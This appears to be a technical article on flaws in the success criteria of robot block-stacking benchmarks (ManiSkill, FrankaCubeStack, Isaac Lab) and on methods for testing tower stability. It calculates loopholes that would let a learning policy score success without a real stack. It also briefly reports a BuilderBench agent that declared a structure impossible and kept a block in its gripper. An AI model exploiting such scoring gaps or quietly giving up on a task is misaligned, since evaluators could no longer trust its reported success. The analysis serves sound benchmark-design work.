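The habit may also go back to the experts in simulation, because the policy that collected the real data had learned from experts of this kind. Their staged reward was only slightly higher for leaving a stacked object than for staying beside it. The reward is 0.8 per step while the gripper stays beside the object. If the gripper leaves, the reward is 1 if the object stays put, and at most 0.2 if it rolls off and the arm can only grasp it again. Leaving is therefore the better choice only if the object stays in place at least 75% of the time, and a near-cylinder on a slope would not stay that often.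 The inward-grasp condition in the released code would not change this if the gripper was open.

The simulation criterion would have rejected all of these placements, because it does not allow the red object to touch the robot. The real robots had no equivalent check. The closest available substitute was the distance between the gripper and the object, which the tracking system and the arm's joint readings could supply. The training reward used that distance, but the real-robot criterion did not.

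### Stable stacks that count as failures

With Triplet 4, the best policy usually placed the red block near the centre of the blue one, but occasionally it placed the block off centre and left it there. Lee and colleagues found this surprising because aligning the centres is the main difficulty of that triplet.

The description does not give the distance between the block and the centre. If the block was less than 3 cm off centre, moving it closer would not have increased the reward, because the sparse reward is the same everywhere inside the cylinder. If it was farther out, the reward was 0 and the policy could have increased it by moving the block. In that case, the policy more likely left the block there because the recordings contained few examples of an arm picking up a stable block and centring it.

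The real-robot criterion wrongly rejects a stable block that sits more than 3 cm off centre on a large blue object. Suppose the blue object is 10 cm long and a 4 cm red cube sits 4 cm from its centre, along its length. The cube's centre is 1 cm inside the edge, so it would take a tilt of about 27 degrees to tip the cube off. Yet the same criterion accepts the precarious cube described earlier, which overhangs by 1.9 cm and falls at a tilt of about 3 degrees.

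The criterion measures distance from the centre of the blue object, but stability depends on distance from the edge of its support. With two 4 cm cubes, the criterion never rejects a stable stack, because the upper cube falls off before it is 3 cm off centre. When the shapes have tops of different sizes, a single fixed tolerance will be too loose for some and too strict for others. The simulation criterion accepts the cube on the long block because its tolerance is 5 cm and the contact flags confirm that the cube is supported.

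Whether an off-centre stack should pass depends on what the score is meant to measure. Lee and colleagues say that Triplet 4 tests precision, and that its stacks count only if the objects' centres are aligned. The same score would underestimate how often the robot leaves one object standing on another.

### Making the gripper leave

Two years later, another DeepMind team used the same five triplets with a stricter rule about release. In *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2023) required the red object to be on the blue one and the point between the fingertips to be at least 10 cm from the red object's centre of mass. As before, they judged success only at the end of the 20 seconds.

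For compact objects, this closes the loophole that the propping gripper may have used. The 15 cm bar in Triplet 3 is a possible exception. The gripper opens to 8.5 cm, so each finger is a little over 4 cm from the midpoint between them. If that midpoint is 10 cm from the bar's centre, the nearer finger can be less than 6 cm from the centre, and the bar extends 7.5 cm. By this calculation, a finger could still balance the bar by pressing down on its end. Lampe and colleagues report no such case.

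Training used ten real robots, with no simulator or human demonstrations. The robots made about 330,000 attempts at six tasks: opening the gripper, grasping, lifting, placing, stacking, and stacking followed by leaving. The policy at the end of this phase succeeded in 26% of attempts. Training a larger network on the stored recordings raised that to 92%, and another 70,000 attempts, made while testing candidate policies, brought the final figure to 96%. The scores for Triplets 1 to 5 were 96%, 97%, 95%, 95% and 98%. Each score is based on 200 attempts, so the differences between them could easily be chance.

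Lampe and colleagues compare their 96% with 82% for the best earlier policy. The earlier figures match those that Lee and colleagues published, so they appear to come from the older, laxer rule on release. That difference works against the new policy. Other differences work in its favour:

- **Force limits:** Lee and colleagues stopped an attempt if the wrist sensor measured more than 2 newtons horizontally or 2.5 vertically. Lampe and colleagues give a limit of 20 newtons.
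- **Data:** the final policy learned from about 400,000 real attempts, against about 85,000 for the earlier one, although the earlier one also had training in simulation behind it.
- **Touch:** the new policy received force readings from the wrist and joints. On Triplet 2, where the arm may have to tip the blue object over gently, adding these readings raised success from 43% to 78% after the first round of training on recordings. Attempts that ended early because of excessive force fell from 30.2% to 5.6%.

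The stricter rule on release did not prevent a high score, but stacking and leaving was harder to learn by itself. With a smaller network, a policy trained on the recordings with only that task's reward scored 74%, compared with 86% when the policy learned all six tasks together. In simulation, Lampe and colleagues also trained a policy on recordings with the single staged reward from the earlier work, but it could not learn to stack consistently. Lee and colleagues' experts had learned from that reward while practising live in simulation, where they could try each new behaviour and see what reward it received.

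Later research has also used the benchmark for larger structures. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) describes simulated tasks in which the arm stacks two objects, stacks three or builds a pyramid, with separate rewards for each arrangement of the colours. The program computes these rewards from the objects' true positions, which the policy does not receive. In such a task the green object can be part of the structure rather than just an obstacle, and a red cube lying across green and blue may earn the reward.

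## How much misalignment do position tolerances let through?

The tipping limit for cubes is easy to calculate, but designers of cube-stacking tasks have chosen alignment tolerances ranging from about half that limit to well beyond it.

### StackCube's tolerance is wider than its support

In ManiSkill's StackCube, an arm has to put a red 4 cm cube on a green one of the same size. According to the documentation, the red cube must be on top "to within half of the cube size", which would be 20 mm, exactly the tipping limit. But the code allows the two centres to be up to 33.3 mm apart horizontally, which is the distance from the centre of the cube's face to a corner, √(20² + 20²) ≈ 28.3 mm, plus 5 mm.

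A plausible reason for measuring to the corner is that the red cube can be displaced that far in that direction before it falls. A circular limit of 20 mm would reject about 21% of the positions in which the red cube stands, while the 33.3 mm limit rejects none. However, only 46% of the positions inside the larger circle put the red cube's center above the green cube's top face. In the other 54%, the red cube falls unless something else holds it up.

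A circular tolerance can't match a square top face exactly. Popov and colleagues' Lego test avoided this problem by measuring the offset along the lower brick's own axes. With a limit of 20 mm along each axis, a test like this for 4 cm cubes would accept exactly the positions in which the upper cube stands, whichever way the lower cube was turned.

StackCube is not unusual in this respect. The worked version of robosuite's test had no alignment limit, and RGB-stacking's limits of 3 cm and 5 cm also exceed the tipping limit for 4 cm cubes.

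StackCube's other three checks therefore have to reject cubes that are too far off centre. The red cube's centre must be 40 mm above the green cube's, give or take 5 mm. The red cube must be almost still, and the gripper must not be grasping it.

Together, these checks work well because the scene contains so few objects. When the green cube is on the table, the red cube's centre must be at least 55 mm above the table, which is too high for the red cube to be touching it. If the red cube is at rest at that height, the green cube, the arm or both must be supporting it. If the arm isn't helping to support it, the red cube must be within the tipping limit, even if the alignment check allows a larger offset.

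The least stable placement that passes without support from the arm has the red cube's center near a corner of the green cube. A red cube displaced by 19.9 mm along both axes has about a quarter of its base on the green cube, and a tilt of 0.3 degrees would tip it over.

Much worse placements can pass if the arm supports the cube. The red cube could be 30 mm off centre, with one finger holding up the side that hangs over the edge. The cube would still count as released if the program registers a grasp only when both fingers grip it. The finger could even tilt the cube by up to 17 degrees by lifting that side, and the cube's centre would stay within the height limit. These loopholes are calculated from the code, and ManiSkill does not report a policy that used them.

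### How long can a toppling cube pass as still?

A cube that has just started to fall can still pass, because it briefly stays within StackCube's speed limits of 1 cm per second and 0.5 radians per second.

Suppose the gripper releases the red cube with its centre a small distance *d* past the green cube's edge, and the cube pivots on that edge without slipping. Gravity turns it with a torque of *mgd*, where *m* is the cube's mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The edge runs almost under the middle of the red cube's base. The cube's moment of inertia about the edge, which measures how hard it is to turn, is therefore about *ms*²/6 + *m*(*s*/2)² = 5*ms*²/12, where *s* is the cube's side. Dividing the torque by the moment of inertia gives the initial angular acceleration:

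α = 2.4*gd*/*s*²

For a 4 cm cube released 1 mm past the edge, this is about 14.7 radians per second squared. The acceleration then increases because the centre moves farther out as the cube tilts. For small tilts, the turning speed after time *t* is

ω = (2*d*/*s*) *k* sinh(*kt*), with *k* = √(1.2*g*/*s*) ≈ 17 per second.

sinh(x) is close to x when x is small and grows exponentially when x is large. The cube reaches the limit of 0.5 radians per second after about 32 milliseconds. Its centre is 2 cm from the edge it pivots on, so the centre reaches the other limit, 1 cm per second, at almost the same time.

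The limit on rotation is loose to allow for false readings from GPU simulation. This makes almost no difference when a cube topples over an edge, because the limit on linear speed catches the cube just as early. The limit on rotation matters mainly for a cube that spins without moving its centre.

Whether the program tests the cube during those 32 milliseconds depends on how often it runs the test. A ManiSkill recording published as *maniskill3 sortandstack v4* has frames 50 milliseconds apart, which suggests that control steps are also 50 milliseconds apart. If the release can come at any moment between two tests, a cube released 1 mm past the edge has about a 65% chance of passing once before it moves too fast. A cube released less than 0.6 mm past the edge is certain to pass at least once.

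Stricter speed limits would help less than one might expect:

| Distance past the edge | Time within the present limits | Time if both limits were halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 144 ms | 104 ms |
| 0.6 mm | 50 ms | 27 ms |
| 1 mm | 32 ms | 17 ms |
| 2 mm | 17 ms | 8 ms |

Halving the speed limits roughly halves how long a cube passes if it starts well past the edge. The cubes closest to balance pass for longest, and for them that time falls by only about a quarter. A duration check would be more effective, and the speed limits could then stay as they are.

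### Centring earns nothing extra

StackCube's wide tolerance also affects training, because the shaped reward uses the same position test as the success criterion. At each step, the policy receives:

- up to 2 for bringing the gripper to the red cube
- 4 to 5 for grasping the cube, with more the closer the cube is to its target
- 6 to 7 once the cube passes the height and alignment checks
- 8 for success

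ManiSkill can also divide all of these by 8, so that the maximum is 1.

Suppose the arm holds the red cube at the right height and moves it in from the side. The reward is about 4.8 just outside the 33.3 mm limit and 6.75 just inside it if the cube is still. The second figure is 6.75 because half of the last point depends on how far the gripper is open, and a gripper holding a 4 cm cube is half open. Moving the cube from there to the exact centre does not increase the reward.

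If the arm then lets go and the cube stays in place, the reward rises to 8. If the cube falls, the reward drops to 2 at most until the arm grasps it again. Ignoring any later recovery, letting go gives a higher average reward than holding on only if the cube stays up at least 79% of the time. Releases spread evenly over the permitted circle would succeed only 46% of the time. The reward therefore favours holding the cube until the policy has learned to centre it, but the policy can learn that only from the results of letting go.

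A 20 mm limit in this stage of the reward would reduce the problem without changing the final success criterion. The policy would still get more reward for moving the cube inward until the cube was safe to release.

### Two arms and no stillness check

ManiSkill also has a two-arm stacking task, in which the right arm puts a green cube on a target and the left arm stacks a blue cube on top. *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.two_robot_stack_cube* uses the same height and alignment limits as StackCube but has no stillness check.

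This lets a toppling cube pass for much longer. If the left arm releases the blue cube 1 mm past the edge and the cube pivots without slipping, it passes until it has tilted by about 39 degrees, when its centre leaves the permitted height range and the permitted circle at almost the same time. The fall to that angle takes about 0.2 seconds, or four control steps, compared with 0.032 seconds in StackCube.

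Even a blue cube released 30 mm off centre passes for about 50 milliseconds, or one control step. So almost any release at the right height and inside the alignment tolerance passes at least once, although more than half of those positions are past the tipping limit. As in robosuite's Stack, a lasting stack still gets more reward in training, here 10 at each of up to 100 steps. The main danger is therefore a success rate that counts an episode as a success at its first pass, even if the cube then falls.

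The release condition is also incomplete. The program checks only whether the left arm is grasping the blue cube and whether the right arm is grasping the green one. If the right arm took the blue cube from the left arm and held it in the air above the green cube, the placement would count as a success.

This loophole is probably hard for a policy to find. The blue cube starts out of the right arm's reach, so the arms would have to pass it between them. The shaped reward also adds as much as 1 point for moving the right arm out of the way during the last approach, so a policy that followed it would have little incentive to bring that arm back.

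### A pyramid that can be a tower

StackPyramid uses three 4 cm cubes. The arm has to put the red cube next to the green one and lay the blue cube across both. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_pyramid* tests all three pairs of cubes with a single function, which has one setting for "next to" and another for "top".

With either setting, the centres must be no more than 61.6 mm apart horizontally, which is the diagonal of a cube's face (56.6 mm) plus 5 mm. This limit is reasonable for the lower pair, because two cubes that touch corner to corner can have their centres 56.6 mm apart. But the same limit applies to the blue cube, whose centre is only 20 mm horizontally from each of the others in a neat pyramid.

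The "next to" setting has no height condition. The "top" setting requires the two centres to differ in height by more than 20 mm, with no upper limit. The code takes the absolute value of the difference, so it doesn't matter which cube is higher.

Several wrong arrangements therefore pass once the red and blue cubes are still and the gripper has let go of them:

- **The blue cube stands on one cube only.** If red and green are touching and blue is exactly on top of red, blue is 40 mm from green horizontally and 40 mm above it, so both "top" tests pass.
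- **The lower cubes are apart.** With their faces parallel, red and green can have a gap of up to 21.6 mm between them. The blue cube can bridge this gap quite securely, but the lower cubes are not next to each other in the ordinary sense.
- **The blue cube is wedged into the gap.** Tilted by 45 degrees, with one edge pointing down between the lower cubes, it can rest on their two inner edges. With the widest permitted gap and equal cubes, the lower two stay put if their friction coefficient with the table is at least about 0.33.
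- **All three cubes form a straight tower.** The horizontal distances are zero and every pair differs in height by at least 40 mm. The tower passes in any order, including with blue at the bottom.
- **The pyramid is upside down.** If the blue cube is on the table and turned by 45 degrees, its corners extend far enough to support red and green side by side on top.

The code also doesn't check whether the green cube is still or whether the gripper is holding it, although the documentation requires the robot to have let go of all three cubes. An arm could stack blue on red, then pick up green and hold it beside them, and the attempt would pass.

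In some attempts, the first half of the task may be done before the arm moves. The cubes start at random positions in an area of 20 by 40 cm, and the settings appear to keep their centres at least 56.6 mm apart. If so, red and green would start close enough to count as "next to" each other in about 2% of attempts, and the arm would only need to put blue on either of them.

StackPyramid offers only a sparse reward, so a policy that learned by trial and error would earn the same reward for any arrangement on the list as for a proper pyramid. A policy that copied demonstrations of proper pyramids could still make mistakes that the criterion counts as successes, such as leaving a wide gap or placing the blue cube on one cube instead of two. The code contains no evidence that either has happened.

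Applying StackCube's position test to blue and each of the lower cubes would remove most of these loopholes. A blue cube centred on red would be at least 40 mm from green, which is more than the 33.3 mm the test allows. The height check would reject every straight tower and the upside-down pyramid. It would still pass the wedged cube, because that cube's centre is only 2.5 mm lower than that of a cube lying flat across a gap of the same width. Rejecting the wedged cube would require checking the blue cube's orientation.

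### FrankaCubeStack accepts a cube in the air

NVIDIA's FrankaCubeStack, a task written for the Isaac Gym simulator, has a much stricter alignment tolerance. In the version included in Rofunc, a robot-learning library, the upper cube is 50 mm wide and the lower one 70 mm. Their centres must be less than 20 mm apart horizontally, although the upper cube would not tip until it was 35 mm off centre.

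A cube at the edge of the tolerance is therefore quite secure. Its centre is still 15 mm inside the edge of the lower cube, and it would have to tilt about 31 degrees to tip over. But the tolerance also rejects many stable placements. The upper cube can stand with its centre anywhere above a 7 by 7 cm face, and the tolerance covers only about 26% of that area, so a cube 25 mm off centre fails even though it is stable.

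The other checks are weaker. The upper cube's centre must be within 20 mm of the height it would have in a finished stack, and the point between the fingertips must be more than 40 mm from the cube's centre. The task does not check contact, orientation or speed.

Suppose the gripper opens with the cube 6 cm above its resting place and then stays still. After falling 4 cm, the cube is far enough from the gripper and low enough to pass, but it is still 2 cm above the lower cube. If it is also close enough to the centre horizontally, it can pass for about 20 milliseconds before it touches the lower cube.

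A cube could also land and slide off. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, an upright cube that crosses the 20 mm limit at about 0.4 metres per second slides past the tipping limit before it stops. A cube could also pass while tumbling, because the height limit is loose. The centre of a 5 cm cube is about 10 mm higher when it balances on an edge than when it lies flat, and about 18 mm higher when it balances on a corner. StackCube's 4 cm cube would fail that task's 5 mm height limit in either position.

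FrankaCubeStack resets the attempt as soon as a placement passes the success check, so no later check can correct a bad placement that passes. A policy may not exploit this, because dropping a cube accurately from 6 cm is harder than setting it down and earns the same final reward.

FrankaCubeStack's shaped reward avoids StackCube's problem with centring. Its alignment term keeps increasing even after the cube enters the permitted circle, until the cube is exactly on target, so the policy can learn to centre the cube before it first lets go.

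### When can blocks side by side pass?

A height test that leaves out an absolute value can accept two cubes side by side on a table as a stack. If *h* is the height of the upper cube's centre minus that of the lower one, in millimetres, a proper stack of 4 cm cubes should have *h* = 40. StackCube requires |*h* − 40| ≤ 5. Without the absolute value, the test would be *h* − 40 ≤ 5, which rejects only cubes that are too high. Cubes side by side have *h* = 0, so *h* − 40 is −40 and they would pass.

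The opposite mistake is to take the absolute value of *h* before subtracting 40. The test | |*h*| − 40 | ≤ 5 rejects cubes that are side by side, but it accepts a stack with the top and bottom cubes swapped. StackPyramid's test, |*h*| > 20, also accepts the swapped order.

Even with a faulty height test, the alignment check may still reject cubes that are side by side. The centres of two equal cubes in that position are at least one cube-width apart, so they can pass only if the alignment tolerance is at least that wide. StackCube's tolerance of 33.3 mm is less than the width of its cubes, so it would reject them. StackPyramid's tolerance of 61.6 mm is wide enough to let them pass, so only the height test could reject them.

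Isaac Lab, the NVIDIA framework that followed Isaac Gym, has a task in which a robot stacks three cubes and a function, cubes_stacked, that decides when the task is complete. In the Franka arm settings (Isaac Lab, 2026), the cubes' centres start 20.3 mm above the table. If the cubes start flat on the table, they are 40.6 mm wide and their tipping limit is half that, 20.3 mm. Cubes lying side by side could therefore pass only if the height test had no lower limit and the alignment tolerance was at least 40.6 mm.

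According to Isaac Lab's *Extensions Changelog*, NVIDIA added the three-cube task in version 0.10.8 of the task package in September 2024 and brought it into line with robosuite's stacking task a week later, in version 0.10.9. In May 2025, version 0.10.35 made the condition for ending the task "more strict". The entry doesn't specify which check changed or why. The change could have been a response to false accepts, but it isn't evidence that cubes side by side had ever passed.

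The function also requires the gripper to be open. 808brick (2026), a contributor who proposed a fix for a crash in cubes_stacked, shows how this works for suction grippers. The simulator reports 1 for a closed gripper, 0 for one that is closing and −1 for an open one, and a cube passes only if it meets the position test and the gripper's value is −1. For the Franka arm, the settings give 4 cm as the open position of each finger, with a threshold of 5 mm. If the function accepts fingers within that threshold, a cube held in a normal grip fails because each finger is only about 2 cm from the middle. A cube propped up by an open finger could still pass.

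According to *Stack Two Cubes*, RoboEval's page on the task, the two cubes must not touch the table at the same time. This rule doesn't require calculating a height difference, so a sign error in that calculation cannot affect the result.

The table compares the four tasks whose limits are known exactly. Its last column lists loopholes found by reading the code and calculating what it allows. None of these sources reports a trained policy that exploited the loopholes.

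| Task | Blocks | Alignment tolerance | Tipping limit | Other checks | Worst placement admitted, by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackCube | 4 cm on 4 cm | 33.3 mm | 20 mm, or 28 mm toward a corner | Height within 5 mm, stillness, no grasp | 30 mm off centre and propped up by one finger, if a grasp requires two |
| Two-robot stacking | 4 cm on 4 cm | 33.3 mm | 20 mm, or 28 mm toward a corner | Height within 5 mm, each arm not grasping its own cube, lower cube's centre within 6 cm of the target's centre | Held in the air by the other arm, or toppling |
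| StackPyramid | Three 4 cm cubes | 61.6 mm for every pair | 20 mm if blue stands on one cube | Blue more than 20 mm above or below the others, red and blue still and not grasped | A straight tower in any order, or an upside-down pyramid |
| FrankaCubeStack | 5 cm on 7 cm | 20 mm | 35 mm | Height within 20 mm, gripper more than 40 mm away | Falling, before it has touched the lower cube |

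## How can a criterion tell whether a whole tower is stable?

The criteria described so far mostly compare two blocks at a time, but a tower can collapse even when every pair in it passes. Suppose three 4 cm cubes form a staircase, each 1.6 cm farther to the right than the cube below. Each cube is within the 2 cm tipping limit of the one under it. But the lowest cube supports both of the others, and their combined centre of mass is 2.4 cm to the right of the lowest cube's centre. This is 4 mm past its edge, so the upper two tip over together.

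Groth, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeStacks*, give the rule for a tower of any height. At each level, treat all the blocks above as a single body and find its centre of mass, the average of the blocks' centres of mass weighted by their masses:

**r** = (*m*₁**r**₁ + *m*₂**r**₂ + …) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + …)

A tower stands if, at every level, the combined center of mass of the blocks above is directly over the area where they touch the block below. It falls if this condition fails at even one level.

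A tower of *n* equal blocks of side *s*, each offset from the one below by the same distance in the same direction, stands only if that offset is less than *s*/*n*. With 4 cm cubes, the limit is 2 cm for two cubes, 1.3 cm for three and 0.8 cm for five. A fixed alignment tolerance that is safe for two blocks therefore becomes unsafe as the tower grows.

The rule also accepts some towers that a pairwise check rejects. If the second cube sits 2.4 cm to the right of the lowest one, it falls when left alone. A third cube placed 1.6 cm to the left of the second holds it down, because the combined centre of mass of the upper two is only 1.6 cm off centre. Groth and colleagues call this counterbalancing. An arm that places one cube at a time and lets go can't build such a tower from the bottom up.

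Three towers of 4 cm cubes are useful for comparing stability tests. Distances in the table are measured to the right from the lowest cube's centre.

| Tower | Second cube | Third cube | Upper two combined | Every pair within 2 cm? | Does it stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 1.6 cm | 3.2 cm | 2.4 cm | Yes | No |
| Precarious | 1.3 cm | 2.6 cm | 1.95 cm | Yes | Yes, until the tilt reaches 0.7° |
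| Counterbalanced | 2.4 cm | 0.8 cm | 1.6 cm | No | Yes, until the tilt reaches 5.7° |

Groth and colleagues restrict their rule to single columns of convex objects with flat, level contacts. The rule can fail if two blocks share a level. *VIA* (2026) sets a task in which two green cubes must rest side by side on one blue cube of the same size. Their combined centre of mass is above the blue cube's centre, so the rule would accept them if it treated them as a single body. But if the cubes are parallel, each green cube's own centre is right above the blue cube's edge, and the slightest error tips it off. Turning the blue cube by 45 degrees solves this by moving its edges outward beyond the green cubes' centres, by about 6 mm for 4 cm cubes. An agent in *BuilderBench* (2025) decided that a structure of this kind was impossible and kept one of the top blocks in its gripper.

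### Calculating every force

Bridges, arches and interlocking bricks need a fuller calculation of the forces. *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (Pun, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a calculation in BrickGPT, a language model that designs Lego structures one brick at a time. The method comes from *StableLego* (2024), which checked the method's predictions against hand-made Lego examples and then applied it to more than 50,000 designs.

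The program lists every force that could act on each brick, including gravity, pressure from the bricks above and below, sideways pushes and friction at the studs. An optimiser then looks for values that balance the forces and torques on every brick while using as little stud friction as possible. If it can't find a balance, or if a connection needs more than 0.98 newtons of friction (roughly the weight of 100 grams), the brick scores 0. Otherwise its score is the unused fraction of the friction limit, so a brick that needs no friction scores 1. The structure counts as stable if every brick scores above 0. For structures of fewer than 200 bricks, the calculation takes about 0.35 seconds on average.

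BrickGPT runs this test when a design is finished. If any brick scores 0, the program removes the first such brick and everything added after it, repeats this until the remainder is stable, and resumes designing from there. Of 250 designs, 98.8% passed with this procedure and 24.0% passed without it. BrickGPT uses the same test to revise the designs and to score them, so the 98.8% is mainly evidence that the program can find designs that pass the test. Pun and colleagues also had people and a pair of robot arms build some of the designs, which is better evidence that the designs stand but covers fewer cases.

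A criterion based on this score should use the lowest score of any brick, because the average can be high even when a structure collapses. Without the removal procedure, the average brick score was 0.947, although about three quarters of the structures failed.

For plain cubes without studs, the solver would reject the staircase but accept the precarious tower. It would give every cube in the precarious tower a score of 1, because the tower balances without stud friction. The score measures the strain on the joints, so it doesn't show how close a loose block is to tipping.

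The solver also accepts the counterbalanced tower, because it checks all the blocks together. Pun and colleagues chose not to test stability after each new brick because many sound designs are unstable when half built. For robot assembly, they search for a building order in which each partial structure stands on its own and withstands the robot's handling.

*ScaffoldM3C* (2026), which also plans block structures, scores these two kinds of stability separately. The first score tests whether each new block is stable with only the earlier blocks in place, and the second tests whether each block is stable in the finished structure. If the counterbalanced tower were built from the bottom up, it would lose points only on the first score. But it would fail the overall measure, which counts only structures that are stable at every step.

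### Letting the simulation run on

In a settling test, the program puts the blocks in place, runs the simulator for a while and checks whether anything has moved. The test needs no separate force calculation.

*Blox-Net* (Goldberg, Kondap and colleagues, 2024) uses this test to help GPT-4o, a vision-language model, design objects such as giraffes and sofas out of blocks. The simulator drops each block onto the structure from above and runs for 500 steps at 240 steps per second, or about 2.1 seconds. The block counts as unstable if it has moved more than 1 cm or turned more than 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees). The program then prompts the model for a correction, giving it two views of the structure and identifying which block moved and in which direction.

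Two seconds is more than long enough for the settling test when the cubes are rigid. The upper part of the staircase turns through 0.1 radians in about 0.1 seconds. A single 4 cm cube released 0.1 mm past the edge of another takes about 0.22 seconds to turn that far. ManiSkill's stillness check can accept that cube just after release, but the settling test rejects it because it measures how far the cube has moved by the end of the two seconds.

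The precarious tower passes however long the simulation runs, because nothing disturbs it. The result for the counterbalanced tower depends on when the test starts. Blox-Net tests after each block, so the second cube falls before the third is placed. A program that placed all three cubes before starting the simulation would accept the tower.

A simulator can also give the wrong result. For the ShapeStacks dataset, Groth and colleagues simulated towers whose stability they had already calculated using the centre-of-mass rule, and discarded those for which imprecision in the simulator led to a different result. A settling test doesn't include this kind of cross-check unless the designer adds one.

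Newer benchmarks also require the stack to settle. In the block-stacking task of *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a humanoid robot carries blocks from one table to another and stacks them. Each block must be within 5 cm horizontally of the one below, and the stack must hold for one second after release. In three sessions, the AI model Astra developed programs that scored 19%, 0% and 0%. These scores don't show that the one-second test is hard to pass, because the robot also had to travel between the tables and each session had time for only eleven full-length attempts.

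### Disturbing the tower

A test has to disturb a tower, or measure how much disturbance it can take, to reject one that falls at a touch. Blox-Net does this in simulation by trying each block at 80 positions on ten circles around the planned one, with radii from 1 to 15 mm, and checking each position for collisions and stability. If the block is unstable at any of these positions, or too close to another block, the program moves it to the average of the positions that worked.

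Goldberg and colleagues had a real robot build five designs ten times each, with and without these changes. The share of attempts that completed the structure rose from 28% to 96%. The gain was largest for a ten-block Taj Mahal, which the robot completed in one of ten attempts without the changes and in all ten with them. Better stability explains only part of the improvement, because the changes also leave more space between blocks, and many of the original failures began when the robot knocked one block with another.

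Blox-Net uses the test to improve designs before the robot builds them. As a success criterion, the test would reject both the precarious and the counterbalanced tower, but also many sound two-cube stacks. A 4 cm cube on another of the same size falls at at least one of the 80 positions if it is more than about 6 mm off centre along one axis. The largest circle should match the disturbance the tower has to withstand, such as the robot's placing error.

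Random shifts are more lenient. *Active Learning of Abstract Plan Feasibility* (Noseworthy, Moses and colleagues, 2021) tested each planned tower with ten sets of random block shifts, with a standard deviation of 5 mm, and accepted it only if it survived all ten. A cube 1 cm off centre on another 4 cm cube would pass about 79% of the time, and the precarious tower less than 1% of the time. However, the same stack can pass once and fail the next time, which is a drawback for a success criterion. Using the same set of shifts every time would make the result repeatable, but a policy could then learn to build stacks that withstand only those shifts.

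A task can also disturb the stack as part of the work. In *SOMA* (2026), a four-legged robot pushes a stack of two cubes to a new place. The reward penalizes misalignment and sudden slipping between the cubes, so the robot has to keep the stack together as it pushes. Stacks of smaller objects were much less stable.

### Predicting a collapse from images

A program can also learn to predict whether a tower will fall. Groth and colleagues trained image classifiers on 20,000 simulated scenes with stacks of two to six objects. Half of the stacks were stable, and the others had either a centre of mass outside its support or an object resting on a curved surface.

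*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reports that the best classifier correctly judged whether simulated stacks of mixed shapes were stable 84.9% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time. On photographs of real stacked cubes, the same classifier was right 66.3% of the time, and a version trained only on cubes was right 74.7% of the time.

Even 84.9% accuracy is low for a success criterion, especially early in training, when most towers are bad. Suppose the classifier misjudges 15% of stable towers and 15% of unstable ones, and only one tower in ten is stable. Out of every 100 towers, it would accept 8.5 stable ones and 13.5 unstable ones, so about 61% of the accepted towers would be unstable.

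To find out what the classifier relied on, Groth and colleagues blurred one small patch of the image at a time and recorded how the prediction changed. In 79.9% of unstable scenes, the patch that changed the prediction most was in the area around the object that caused the fall and the first object to fall. However, a random point on the tower would be in this area 59% of the time.

The training labels divide towers only into stable and unstable, so the precarious tower and the counterbalanced tower both count as stable, and a perfect classifier would accept them. In one experiment, the researchers froze an unstable T-shaped structure in the simulator and used the classifier to choose where to put a counterweight. The chosen position usually kept the structure from collapsing.

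### Learning from towers that fell

An image can't show that a block is heavier on one side. Noseworthy and colleagues built plywood blocks and hid a lead ball in some of them, so that a block's centre of mass could be far from its middle. A criterion based on geometric centres can be wrong even for a stack of two such blocks.

A robot arm built 400 towers over 55 hours, choosing those whose outcomes would be most informative for its model. After each placement, a camera on the wrist checked whether the block was where it should be. Ten neural networks learned from these results to predict whether the robot could build a given tower. Their input included each block's size, mass and centre of mass. Each network was structured like the centre-of-mass rule, with every block connected to the blocks above it.

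The researchers then gave the robot new blocks and three goals: the tallest tower, the longest overhang and the largest unsupported area. For each goal, a planner searched for the best five-block tower that a given test accepted, and the robot tried to build it. The table shows how many of the ten towers for each goal stood.

| Test used by the planner | Tallest tower | Longest overhang | Largest unsupported area |
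|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, no placing error | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Simulation with random shifts | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Learned from real towers | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Only 11 of the 30 towers planned with the exact calculation stood, even though it used the blocks' true masses and centres of mass. The planner chose towers very close to falling because they had the longest overhang, and small placing errors brought them down. A policy rewarded for overhang could also learn to build towers this close to falling if its success criterion tested only for balance.

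With the learned test, 27 of 30 towers stood, compared with 24 for the random shifts, a difference small enough to be chance. The networks learned only from towers that the robot's own errors had disturbed, so they would probably reject the precarious tower. They would also reject the counterbalanced one, because Noseworthy and colleagues count a tower as feasible only if every partial tower also stands. That rule makes sense for a robot that places one block at a time, but the rejection would be a false reject if the question were only whether the finished tower is stable.

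### Grading stability

A criterion can also give a tower a stability score, so that a cube 0.1 mm inside the tipping limit scores lower than a centred one.

*Autonomous robotic stone stacking with online next best object target pose planning* (2017) describes a system for balancing irregular stones, which have no obvious top face or centre line. Wermelinger, Furrer and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Stone Tower Creations with a Robotic Arm*, give a shorter account of the work and report a trial. In a simulator, the program pulls a new stone toward the tower until it touches at three or more points. It requires the stone's centre of mass to be above the support area and the stone to be nearly still, and then gives the position a cost with four parts:

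- the inverse of the support area, so a broader base costs less
- the stone's kinetic energy
- the distance between its centre of mass and that of the stone below
- the angle between the support surface's normal and the thrust line, the line along which the load passes down the tower

The program adjusts the position to lower the value of an objective function, repeats the search from other random orientations, and chooses the stone and position with the lowest value it finds.

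The published formula for the fourth part doesn't match its description. It uses the dot product of the two directions, which is largest when they line up, so minimising it would favour misalignment. Liu, Choi and Napp also describe this part as a deviation between the two directions, so the program presumably used a corrected form.

In 11 attempts to stack four limestone pieces, the robot placed all four in two, failed on the fourth stone in six and failed on the third in three. The average cost of the failed placements was 2.5 times that of the last successful ones, so a higher cost was some indication that a placement would fail. With so few attempts and weights chosen by hand, these results don't provide a reliable cutoff.

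The cost function rewards a large support area but ignores the distance from the centre of mass to that area's edge, so a stone with a broad base can have a low cost even when it is about to tip. It would also reject the second cube of the counterbalanced tower, because each new stone must balance before the next is placed.

*LMBuild* (2026), a benchmark for generated structures, measures this distance directly. It combines the distance with the structure's height to estimate how far the structure can tilt and how well it resists a sideways push near the top. It then compares both values with those of a similar real product, because a tall object and a wide, low one shouldn't need the same margin.

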